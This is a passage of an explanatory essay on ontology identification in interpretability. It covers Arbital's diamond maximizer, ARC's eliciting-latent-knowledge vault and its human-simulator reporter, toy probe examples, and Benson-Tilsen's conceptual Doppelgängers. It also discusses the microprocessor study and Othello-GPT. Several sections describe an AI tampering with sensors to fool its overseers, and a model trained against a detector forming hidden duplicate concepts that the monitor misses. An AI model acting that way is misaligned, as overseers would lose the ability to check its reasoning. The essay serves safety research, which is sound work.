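# Ontology Identification in Interpretability: Can Empirical Methods Handle Look-Alike and Novel Concepts?

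## What it means to identify a model's ontology

Ontology identification is the attempt to find out which concepts an AI model uses to represent the world, and how they relate to the ones people use. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what kinds of things there are. AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for the concepts and relations a person or model uses to represent the world. *Ontology*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature appeared, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each group certain objects together as chairs. Their groupings overlap almost entirely, so Alice can talk to Bob about chairs and predict how he will react to one. Nothing guarantees such an overlap between a person and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules someone wrote.

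Interpretability research studies the insides of neural networks, mostly with empirical methods. Researchers propose that some internal quantity represents a concept, then run experiments to check. Critics, chiefly the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argue that this finds concepts the researchers already recognise but misses concepts that are new to people, as well as separate concepts that play similar roles in one mind. To judge this criticism, we need to know what would count as a successful identification. A thought experiment about diamonds is a good place to start.

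### A goal written in terms of carbon

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given an unphysically large computer. He chose diamond because its definition looks crisp. The amount of diamond in the universe is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and counting them requires no theory of human welfare. Unlimited computing power removes other difficulties, but he still considered the problem difficult and open.

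Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the reasons. The designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and a proton consists of quarks, but quarks may consist of something more fundamental. Or the designers may know all of this and still not know where the diamonds are in the agent's model of the world.

An agent such as AIXI-tl treats every computer program below a certain length and running time as a hypothesis about its surroundings, and gives most weight to the programs that have best predicted its sensory input. Suppose that input comes from a webcam. The designers understand only each program's output, a predicted stream of webcam data. The best program presumably represents the environment, perhaps atom by atom, but there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in the world an arbitrary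 program describes. The designers can therefore only make the agent pursue a certain webcam picture, and the agent will do well by having pictures of diamonds held in front of the webcam.

One way to repair this is to choose the format of the agent's hypotheses in advance. Suppose the designers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and build an agent that represents every hypothesis as a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is then a short program that counts the type-6 tokens whose list holds exactly four other type-6 tokens, and it can be run on any future the agent considers.

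Then the agent receives evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had turned out to be nuclei with six protons, and would go on valuing diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. The agent cannot take it, because all its hypotheses describe universes of classical atoms. The simplest one that fits the new data contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. The agent's program still counts type-6 tokens, but those tokens are atoms in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Under this hypothesis, real diamonds are patterns in the computation and contain no type-6 tokens, so the agent ends up maximizing something other than diamond.

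In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) described the general problem that when an agent replaces its model of the world, its original goal may be undefined in the new one. He also proposed a solution, which Colthurst (2013) summarises. The agent has a utility function on the old set of states, U: O1 → R, and needs one on the new set, U′: O2 → R, so it builds a map between the two sets from information about how its actions shift the probabilities in each. However, Arbital's page lists no candidate formula that would give the commonsense result for diamonds.

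Rebinding also requires choices that the old concept left open. Once the agent's model includes neutrons, it can represent carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier by two neutrons. The type-6 tokens don't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, so part of what looks like translation is a decision about what to value.

According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise long before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would revise that model as it learned. Switching to a more efficient representation of diamonds could break its goal, just as a discovery about quarks could. Neural networks raise this version of the problem from the start because training, rather than a designer, determines how they represent information.

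### The vault and the two reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) restated the problem for systems that learn their model of the world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a vault that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators, which together are too complicated for a person to operate. A trained predictor takes the camera stream and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

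Some of those action sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, but in a format people don't know. The proposal is to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

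People have to provide the training answers, and they can do so reliably only when they understand what happened. So a weak AI operates the vault, and its plans, including some clumsy tampering, are simple enough for people to follow. People label each episode, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly about plans nobody can follow.

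To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the person and the predictor each use a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A *direct translator* searches those points for the diamond and sets the person's variable accordingly. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

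The two reporters, the translator and the simulator, give the same answers on every training episode. When an ordinary plan leaves the diamond in place, the translator answers yes, and the simulator also answers yes because a person watching the video would think so. The label is yes too. When a theft is clumsy, both answers and the label are no. When an attempt to cover the camera is clumsy, the person notices, so the answers and the label still agree. The researchers picked these episodes because people judge them correctly, so what a person would believe matches the truth in every one. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the labels don't favor either one.

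The two disagree when a stronger AI finds a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. The translator then answers no, while the simulator answers yes. Adding that episode to the training set would not help, because the person labeling it would also answer yes, which would reward the simulator. Any other honest labeling mistake would also favor the simulator.

Better labels help up to a point. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and a human operator exploits one that the observers aren't checking. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observers gets it wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would check all hundred flaws and match the labels again. It would still fail on an attack that relies on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but gradient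 descent, the procedure that trains networks, may acquire such knowledge more efficiently than anything resembling science can. People could adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". ARC's researchers reserve the term ontology identification for a simplified setting in which the learned model does inference in an unfamiliar probabilistic model, and the challenge is to find how that model corresponds to the human one.

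If labels cannot distinguish between the reporters, a penalty on complexity might. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the translator's size grows with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human model, so a large enough predictor can make the translator the more complex of the two.

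ARC's method is a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a case where it fails, however unlikely. A counterexample shows that a strategy carries no guarantee, but not that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the more natural thing to learn. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting what a model has learned. Experiments with truth probes on language models bear on what ordinary training produces in practice.

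*How are you dealing with ontology identification?* (Jenner, 2022) expresses the same point as a formula. Human values, if anyone could write them down, would be a function U_human on states of the world as people conceive them. An AI needs a function U_AI on states in its own representation. Given a translation τ from the AI's states to the human ones, U_AI = U_human ∘ τ, which translates a state and then evaluates it. When developers train a system on people's ratings of videos, they use a τ without noticing it. This τ, which maps each video to what people think is happening in it, is the human simulator. A better theory of human irrationality would not remove the need for a translation, because the values it recovered would still apply to human concepts. One commenter objected that such a theory could treat the fooled rater as someone who cares about the real diamond and is biased about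 videos. This is formally correct, but it moves τ into the account of the bias, where somebody still has to find it.

### Reading a small network

Interpretability researchers look for τ piece by piece, by asking which activations represent what. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A toy network small enough to check by hand can illustrate the researchers' tools and how each can fail.

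Suppose the network receives two inputs about a plan for the vault. The input d is 1 if the plan leaves the diamond on the pedestal, p is 1 if the plan puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and each is 0 otherwise. (A real predictor would have to work these out from the raw actions.) The network computes three activations, h1 = d + p, h2 = d − p and h3 = d. If h1 is at least 1, it predicts that the camera will show a diamond. It also predicts that a scale under the pedestal will register (h1 + h2)/2 diamonds. The network doesn't use h3 for either prediction.

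| Plan | d | p | h1 | h2 | h3 | Camera | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, no picture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No diamond, no picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond and picture | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from activations, and a *linear probe* uses only a weighted sum, here a·h1 + b·h2 + c·h3. Say a researcher trains a linear probe to read "diamond on the pedestal" and has only plans without pictures. On those plans all three activations equal d, so the sum is (a + b + c)·d, and any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect probe. On the picture-only plan the sum is a − b and the right answer is 0, so only probes with a = b get it right. A probe that reads h1 alone returns 1, which is what a person watching the camera would answer, so it is a simple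 human simulator. It is also a *look-alike*, meaning a different quantity that agrees with the concept on all the data the researcher had for testing.

An *intervention* deliberately changes an activation to test whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. In the plan with a diamond and no picture, setting h3 to 0 changes neither prediction, although h3 correctly records the diamond in all four rows. Setting h1 to 0 instead removes the diamond from the predicted video, but the predicted scale reading becomes half a diamond. The network never reaches that state by itself. Subtracting 1 from all three activations together takes both predictions to 0, as it should. The same subtraction from the "diamond and picture" row gives the "picture only" row, where the camera still shows a diamond and the scale is empty.

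So the pattern (1, 1, 1) is a better unit for "diamond" than any single activation, and (1, −1, 0) is the corresponding unit for "picture". A *feature* is a direction or pattern like these that researchers treat as one unit of what the model represents.

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can be trained without anyone first naming the concept. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active features out of a large learned list. People then try to work out what each feature means. In the toy case, a list with (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0) can rebuild every row. But if the list has room for a third feature, (2, 0, 1), the autoencoder can rebuild each row with at most one active feature. That is sparser, and it makes "diamond and picture together" look like a separate concept. An autoencoder trained only on plans without pictures would not need a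 feature for pictures.

### Four standards for a correct mapping

Whether it is correct to say that a pattern stands for the diamond depends on how strict a standard one applies. It is useful to distinguish four standards, each of which includes the ones before it.

The least demanding criterion is that the information can be read from the activations. On plans without pictures, h1, h2 and h3 all meet it. Meeting it shows that the activations carry the information, but not that anything in the model depends on it. The evidence is even weaker when the probe is complicated, because the probe may be computing the concept from other information in the activations.

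A stricter standard is that the model uses the information. Interventions can test this, and h3 fails the test. The activation h1 would pass if the investigator checked only the camera prediction, so the result depends on which behaviours the investigator thinks to check.

A stricter standard requires the mapping to hold in unfamiliar situations. The average of h1 and h2 meets this standard, but h1 alone does not. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), named in the title of ARC's report, concerns this standard because the direct translator and the human simulator differ only on cases people cannot label, so labeled data cannot distinguish them. We can check the standard in the toy network because we have a table of every possible plan. Nobody has such a table for a real model, so a claim to meet the standard there rests on an argument about untested cases.

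The most demanding standard is that the mapping leaves out nothing relevant, and what is relevant depends on the purpose. Someone who can read d perfectly still does not know that the plan puts a picture in front of the camera. That may not matter if the only question is whether the diamond is safe, but it matters most if the question is whether the system is fooling its observers. In a real model, the mapping might omit a second, internally separate version of a concept already found (Benson-Tilsen's conceptual Doppelgänger), or a concept people have no word for yet. Christiano and colleagues worried most about mismatches so messy that a person would not recognise the model's units as abstractions at all. They could recognise some structures and computations in the language models of 2021, but a great deal of what they saw was unrecognisable to them.

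### Whether networks have ontologies at all

All of this assumes that there is an ontology to find. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, a post that its author marks as quite uncertain, casts doubt on this assumption. In the usual picture, as the post describes it, a function O turns the input into internal terms and a reasoner R then works on those terms, so the whole system is F(x) = R(O(x)). A loose reading requires only that some such pair reproduce the system's behaviour, while a strict reading requires a point in the actual sequence of computational steps where O stops and R begins.

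The post objects that this picture comes from how thinking feels to people from the inside, and that there is little evidence that it applies to other minds. An image-recognition network builds increasingly elaborate features layer by layer, and it may keep filtering in the same way to the end, with no stage where reasoning takes over. Or there may be too many ontologies, because the line between ontology and reasoning can be drawn in several places, each giving a different set of terms. Even in the toy network, one can call d and p the ontology and treat everything after them as reasoning, or draw the line after h1, h2 and h3.

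Others use the word more broadly. *Clarifying Alignment Fundamentals Through the Lens of Ontology* (Ihrig, 2024) treats a neural network as a central example of an ontology, in which every neuron counts as a concept even though people cannot understand most of them. A commenter on the sceptical post went further and attributed an ontology to a light sensor that switches a wire on above a certain brightness. Definitions this broad answer the doubt, but uninformatively, because a network can have concepts in this sense whether or not any of them matches a human one.

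In the discussion under Jenner's post, a sceptic also objected that the framing has little practical use, comparing ontology identification to no-free-lunch theorems, general impossibility results that every working method gets around and that hardly anyone needs to think about. The respondent conceded that the right translation might emerge by default, but called that scary to rely on without better arguments. The respondent also conceded that the framing is not obviously the best one for any single problem, but valued it for showing that several problems are closely related: giving people enough information to compare plans, carrying human values over into an AI's terms, detecting deceptive reasoning, and deciding whether a researcher has interpreted a neuron correctly. Each requires a map between the model's states and human concepts, and some way to tell whether that map is correct.

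A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), had argued nearly the opposite, that the name covers many problems of varying difficulty, each needing its own method. One broad category concerns granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes things. The two positions can be reconciled. A correct τ is needed both when carbon turns out to be made of protons and electrons and when a video fools a person, but a method that handles the change of detail in the first case may not help with the missing observation in the second.

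The doubt about ontologies affects some of the four standards more than others. A researcher can show that a model carries and uses information about the diamond without first dividing the network into an ontology and a reasoner. But showing that nothing relevant is missing requires some idea of what the full list would contain, and there may be more than one full list if the network can be divided in several equally good ways.

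## The argument that empirical methods find only familiar concepts

To show that a mapping leaves out nothing relevant, researchers need methods that can find things they were not looking for. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that empirical interpretability has such methods. He made the case in the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024), a LessWrong post by yams, Jones and colleagues about the kinds of researchers AI safety organisations wanted to hire.

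Benson-Tilsen had warned newcomers about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the light is good instead of where the lost object is likely to be. A commenter named Bloom partly agreed, but thought interpretability researchers could still work on problems closer to the hard part of alignment, such as ontology identification. Benson-Tilsen replied that empirical work on ontology identification is "pretty useless" because it concentrates on things researchers can recognise. As far as he knew, it did not try to avoid conceptual Doppelgängers, which are separate concepts that serve overlapping functions in one mind. He said it also did not handle diasystemic novelty, his term for new understanding made of many coordinated shifts across a mind, or the question of where a mind's new ideas come from.

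He later softened one part of this, adding that ELK does seem to address Doppelgängers in its problem statement, though not in any proposed solution. He gave no reason, but the vault example suggests one. A predictor could contain both its own record of where the diamond is and a model of what people believe about the diamond, and ARC wanted a reporter that reads the predictor's own record.

In the same discussion under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, Benson-Tilsen separately objected that interpretability researchers study large language models, which he does not consider minds. If they are not, even a complete account of one might reveal little about a future system that is a mind. The argument about familiar concepts concerns methods, so any network can provide evidence on it, including one that plays board games. A method that found a new concept in such a network would count against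 the argument, though Benson-Tilsen could still deny that the method would work on a mind.

### Two concepts of one thing

Benson-Tilsen described the Doppelgänger in a 2022 essay, *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*. Suppose people watch a mind's thoughts to check whether it plans to harm them. They have located its concept of a coffee cup, Z, and assume it thinks about coffee cups only when it uses Z. A Doppelgänger of Z is a concept Z′ that serves some of the same functions in the mind but is "psychically distinct" from Z. He admits that this phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that Z′ is physically separate from Z, that the mind uses Z′ in a different set of contexts, or that nothing in the mind treats the two as related. In each case, the mind can use Z′ to think about coffee cups while the observers see no sign of Z.

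People have Doppelgängers too. Someone who hasn't learned that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus has two concepts of one planet. Benson-Tilsen also imagines a person with a brain lesion who talks as though blind but reaches straight for the handle of a cup. He also describes someone who can picture how to undo a rotation or a stretch and has written a program that inverts matrices. Both abilities involve inverting linear maps, but the person may not notice when the program gives an answer they could recognize as wrong by picturing the map.

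None of these people is hiding anything, but a Doppelgänger can also be used to deceive, as when an organisation has one idea of a subject for press conferences and another for its decisions. Benson-Tilsen expects that punishing a mind for thinking about X would produce Doppelgängers by default, because the mind would still need to understand a world that contains X and would look for the nearest way of doing so that nobody had blocked. By this argument, developers who trained a model to avoid triggering a detector could end up with a model that thinks about X in ways the detector misses.

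One could search for Z′ by looking for anything in the mind that shares a lot of information with Z. He thinks this might catch blatant deception, where the mind puts on a show of fake thoughts with Z and does its real thinking with an exact copy. But a Doppelgänger can be much less obvious:

- It can be partial, covering the size and weight of a cup but not what people use it for.
- It can be diffuse, spread through many other skills and pieces of knowledge, so that no single place holds much of it.
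- The mind can rebuild it from other knowledge when needed and keep nothing in between.
- It can divide the subject differently. The mind might compute how to move an object of a certain shape and density without ever connecting the result to coffee.

He adds that a Doppelgänger can be encrypted, stored outside the mind, or so deep in its structure that someone who thinks in terms of Z would find it alien. The differently divided kind would be hard to identify with a sparse autoencoder, which might have one feature for the shape and another for the density. Researchers could label both correctly without seeing that together they function as the concept "cup".

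Benson-Tilsen calls the converse difficulty the X-and-only-X problem. A mind may understand something about several things through a single element. In the toy vault network, for example, h1 = d + p carries information about both the diamond and the picture. So researchers who correctly find that an element is about diamonds still can't conclude that it is only about diamonds.

Doppelgängers are easy to confuse with look-alikes, such as the human simulator or h1 in the toy network. Suppose this network also uses h3 alone to decide whether to lock the vault. Both h3 and the average of h1 and h2 equal d on every possible plan, so neither is a look-alike. If a researcher who has found only the average subtracts 1 from h1 and h2 to erase the diamond, the camera and scale predictions both fall to 0, but the network still locks the vault. A researcher misled by a look-alike is wrong about what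 the found quantity represents, while one misled by a Doppelgänger is right about that but wrong to think that nothing else in the network represents the same thing.

### Four kinds of novelty

A Doppelgänger can be a second version of a concept people know perfectly well. Diasystemic novelty concerns understanding that the mind did not have before. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen sorts new understanding by how it connects to the rest of a mind. *Endosystemic* novelty fits in beside existing elements and connects to them as they connect to each other. *Diasystemic* novelty consists of many shifts in existing elements and relations that add up to a coherent pattern. *Parasystemic* novelty belongs to a subsystem that is tightly integrated within itself but only loosely connected to everything else. *Ectosystemic* novelty stands next to the mind with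 hardly any integration. He explains the terms mostly by analogy:

| Kind of novelty | If a mind were a language | If a mind were a program |
|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | A new word | A new function |
| Diasystemic | A grammatical innovation | A rewrite from object-oriented to functional style that reveals underlying structure |
| Parasystemic | Scientific jargon, or a dialect | The use of a library |
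| Ectosystemic | An encounter with a foreign language | An exchange with a separate system through an interface |

Object-oriented code groups data with the operations that act on it, while functional code passes data through a series of functions. Rewriting a program from one style to the other changes nearly every part of it slightly, and no single line contains the whole change.

He describes these as overlapping regions rather than strict categories, and familiar examples can be hard to place. He suspects that for most people the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics is closer to parasystemic, because they keep everyday physical intuition, Newtonian mechanics and quantum mechanics as separate subsystems and use each for different purposes. It would be diasystemic if it were an ontological crisis, as people often say it is. Diasystemic novelty can also be explicit, as when someone reads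 about a general method of reasoning and then deliberately applies it everywhere.

Benson-Tilsen compares endosystemic novelty to a movement along one basis vector, which changes a single coordinate, and diasystemic novelty to a movement along a vector that has a positive dot product with many basis vectors. If each of 10,000 coordinates shifts by 0.01, the total movement has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, the same as when one coordinate shifts by 1. A researcher who inspects coordinates one at a time and ignores any change below 0.05 would miss it. A linear probe could easily read the combined shift, which is a single direction, but the difficulty in this simplified picture is knowing what to look for, because someone would first have to label examples by whether they contain the new pattern.

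A concept can be new only to the model, or new to people as well. When a model begins to reason with probabilities, the concept is new to the model, but researchers already understand it and can test for it. If people don't have the concept either, nobody can write the labels for such a test.

### Reading an alien computer's memory

Benson-Tilsen explored this harder situation in a thought experiment, also from 2024. Explorers in the ruins of an alien civilisation find a working computer. They can watch its memory switch on and off in complicated patterns, but they don't know what it is computing. They have to work out the program's data structure, which no human has thought of.

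Benson-Tilsen illustrates the difficulty by replacing the alien structure with a hash table and the explorers with someone who has never heard of one. A hash table stores each item at a location that the computer calculates from the item itself, so it can later find the item without searching. The memory contains few clues to this idea. Different data cause different collisions, where two items get the same location. The table may occupy another region of memory the next time the program runs, and if the calculation starts from a random seed, even the same data produce a new pattern. An expert on hash tables might still recognise one, but someone without the concept could not. That person could propose ideas and keep those that quickly improve predictions of the memory, but Benson-Tilsen thinks this makes the right idea harder to find, because the steps towards it may not improve any prediction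 at first.

He also denies that good predictions amount to understanding. A detailed physical simulation of a calculator would predict its behaviour, but the simulation's builder might still not know that the calculator performs addition. Someone who understood hash tables, by contrast, could build one from scratch, adapt the idea to another purpose, or explain it.

His advice to the person in front of the computer is to go away and write useful programs. Sooner or later the work will call for something like a hash table, and the person will invent it and then know what to look for. Applied to minds, the advice is to develop concepts by examining one's own thinking, with the help of philosophy and mathematics. This works only if people who work on the same kind of problem arrive at the same idea. That is plausible for hash tables, which many programmers need, but less so for a concept that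 a model found in a field where people have worked for centuries without finding it.

### A processor studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out something close to this thought experiment. They applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. A simulation gave them the state of all 3510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers already understand this chip at every level, so they could compare each method's results with how the chip works.

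They first disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1560 stopped all three games. That leaves 385 that mattered for some games but not others. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, so a transistor that Donkey Kong needs in order to start may have no special connection to that game, and calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be misleading.

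They then plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few showed a strong relation to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly related to pixel brightness, and suspected the pattern reflected differences between stages of the game. A researcher without that knowledge could easily have mistaken these look-alikes for brightness detectors.

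Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold the chip's working data, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*, and during *Donkey Kong* it suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

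The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors during *Space Invaders* to six signals. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they already knew. Some matched the clock that synchronizes the chip, and one matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. These matches are correct, but they reveal little about how the processor computes. Without the 25 known signals, the researchers would have had six signals they could not label, as Benson-Tilsen predicts will happen to anyone facing unfamiliar concepts.

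However, the study does not establish that data alone can never lead to the right concepts. Jonas and Kording describe it as a check on the naive use of standard methods. They simulated only the start of each game, so they never observed much of what the chip can do. They thought the experiments with disabled transistors would have been more informative if the tasks had isolated a single operation. They also suggested that a person who already understood binary numbers might be able to find the circuit that adds them, and they cautioned against generalising from processors to brains.

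Neuroscience methods are closely related to those used in AI. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes are essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading information from brain scans. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that researchers who validate such tools on simple test data with known answers may end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect.

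More careful interventions don't entirely remove the problem of look-alikes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It then searched every subset of neurons for parts that behaved, under intervention, like the steps of each of two candidate algorithms, and found perfect matches for both. Researchers who tested only one of the algorithms could have concluded that the network uses it.

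### Replies to the argument

In the 2024 discussion, a commenter whose name Benson-Tilsen shortened to "sname" saw no reason to think these questions were impossible to study empirically, though perhaps nobody had studied them yet. Researchers could, for example, compare the features in two transformers (the type of network behind most language models), one trained on images and the other on text. The commenter would have been very surprised if the features matched one-to-one. Such a comparison would show whether two models represent the same things differently, but not whether either contains a Doppelgänger.

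Benson-Tilsen answered, half joking, that when people try to study these things empirically they do something else instead, and that this is itself empirical evidence. The commenter attributed this to the field's small size, roughly guessing that between 100 and 1,000 people worked on interpretability full time and perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 more dabbled in it. Many questions had therefore not yet been studied, and topics are hard to study until someone develops a way to do it. Benson-Tilsen agreed that it would be good to try, but replied that nothing guarantees a convenient path to the important problems.

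Another commenter thought the field was already heading in the right direction. They said that doppelgängers were a fairly standard criticism of sparse autoencoders, and that researchers might well encounter diasystemic novelty when studying how networks change during training, especially when abilities appear suddenly. They also said that research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, might bear on creativity. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of this had produced results on the core difficulties. The commenter knew of no clear progress and said their argument was about the field's direction.

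Two years later, researchers have made some progress, mostly in how they state the problem. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint as Benson-Tilsen. They argue that most research begins with a concept people already have, because probes need labels and contrastive methods need someone to sort two sets of examples by a chosen property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes concepts without a clear human counterpart as underexplored.

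Pierucci and colleagues suggest a way forward when they separate *identifying* a representation from *interpreting* it. Researchers might locate an internal pattern, measure when it is active and predict what happens when they change it, without being able to say what it means. If so, they could detect a novel concept before anyone understands it, although Benson-Tilsen could reply that predicting its effects is like simulating the calculator.

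Pierucci and colleagues also argue from cardinality that there are more possible distinctions than human descriptions. The finite descriptions in any language can be listed one after another, but an infinite set of internal states has too many subsets to list, so most subsets have no finite description. This argument is weaker for real networks, which have a finite number of parameters, each stored with finite precision. Those parameters form a finite description of every distinction the network computes. People may not understand that description, but the counting argument does not show whether they could. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat the presence of such distinctions in trained models as an empirical question.

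*Concept frustration* (2026) also addresses how to detect that a list of concepts is incomplete, in models that must make their decisions through concepts chosen by human experts. If the list omits information that the task requires, the known concepts can appear to contradict each other, and researchers can use those contradictions as a warning. This is limited progress on novelty, because the contradictions can show that something is missing but not what it is.

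Benson-Tilsen himself raised another defence, that simple problems provide training for hard ones, and thought it was probably true to some extent. Easier work builds knowledge and tools, and explains away odd results that might later distract people. But he wanted researchers to distinguish what their work addresses now from what it might address later, and to think now about what could ever succeed. The commenter sname argued for testing techniques first because, as in mountaineering, the parts that look hard from a distance may not be the hard parts of the climb. Benson-Tilsen replied that, in this analogy, the researchers weren't trying to reach the mountain.

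He did predict that people who applied interpretability to actual minds would have some early successes and then find that their methods stopped working. New methods would increasingly resemble reflection on one's own thinking. Progress would stop altogether once the mind began to form concepts new to humanity, and people would need another way to learn those concepts. Evidence that researchers had learned new concepts from a network would therefore weaken this prediction, at least for those who accept networks as a fair test.

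In the discussion, the commenter sname suggested training a model on both functional and object-oriented code, teaching it to write documentation for object-oriented code only, and then checking whether it could document functional code. Benson-Tilsen objected that this seemed to measure how well an ability generalises, while his claim was about what an outside interpreter can notice. He suggested instead studying a mind that plays gambling games and predicts simple physical systems but has no explicit understanding of Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising probabilities as evidence arrives. The interpreter would have access to only some of the mind's internals, perhaps only at certain times, and would have to notice that implicit Bayesian reasoning was increasing in many places before the mind made it explicit.

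Benson-Tilsen called this "easy mode" if the interpreter already knows about Bayesian reasoning, and said he preferred theory to such studies. His discussion partner found it interesting but too large for a pilot project. Even so, the proposal supports part of the reply that these questions can be tested by experiment. Researchers could test whether a method detects diasystemic novelty that is new only to the model, and failure would be strong evidence against the method. Success would leave open whether the method could detect an idea that is also new to the researchers.

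In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, Dmitry Vaintrob replied that he agreed with the alien-computer argument "only about 50%". He argues that humanity has already worked out an extremely alien computer, namely physics. Space, time, waves and particles all turned out to be very different from what people had supposed, and physicists learned this mostly by adjusting old theories to new data. Between 1900 and 1925 they assembled a theory of allowed and forbidden electron orbits that roughly fitted their measurements, though everyone admitted it made no sense. Heisenberg then arranged numbers from that theory into a matrix, which led to a better theory. On this view, researchers can start with sloppy ideas and improve them, and they often reach the same result from different starting points.

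This is a counterexample to the idea that people must have the right concepts before data can help them. Commenters doubted how far it extends. One noted that physicists have almost unlimited data and can check their theories easily, and another argued that physics is unusually easy to break into parts that people can understand separately. Someone replied that interpretability researchers have even better access to data and tests, but conceded that what they want to understand is complicated and harder to describe with elegant mathematics.

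Benson-Tilsen also thought that Faraday, who experimented with magnets and currents, was much closer to the phenomenon he wanted to understand than someone watching a hash table in memory is to theirs. Neural networks seem to lie between these cases. Their parameters stay fixed after training, so a pattern can keep its meaning across inputs, and researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they like. But these advantages help only if researchers can tell when an explanation is wrong.

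### Four questions for the cases

The dispute is easier to settle for particular experiments than for interpretability as a whole. Four questions can be asked about each experiment, and the microprocessor study provides example answers.

1. Did the researchers choose the concept in advance? Jonas and Kording did when they compared their six signals with 25 known ones. A match of this kind can confirm that a familiar concept is present, but says little about a method's ability to discover others.

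2. Could a look-alike have passed the tests? The transistors that seemed to respond to brightness would have passed a test based on correlation alone. The answer depends on which alternatives the researchers considered and whether their data or interventions could rule them out.

3. Would the researchers have noticed a Doppelgänger? If two transistors can do the same job, disabling either one alone has no effect, and both appear unnecessary. To find such pairs, researchers have to remove what they have found and then look for whatever still does its work.

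4. Would they have noticed a novel concept? They might have detected an unexplained pattern, or they might have gone on to learn what it meant. Jonas and Kording's compression method could produce a signal that matched nothing on their list, but it offered no way to turn that signal into an idea.

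## Looking for a known world model in Othello and planetary orbits

Researchers can check a translation most easily when they already know the world that a network has to represent. In Othello, a short program can compute the exact position after any sequence of moves. For simulated planets, Newton's laws give the force on each one. Both cases show how hard it is to establish that a network has a familiar concept, though neither can show whether a method would discover a new one.

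### Reading a board from a list of moves

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which discs are black and which are white.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They treated each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc as a word, and the network learned to predict the next word. It received no rules or description of the board, not even which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation,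 the researchers trained another version on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. This version had an error rate of 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

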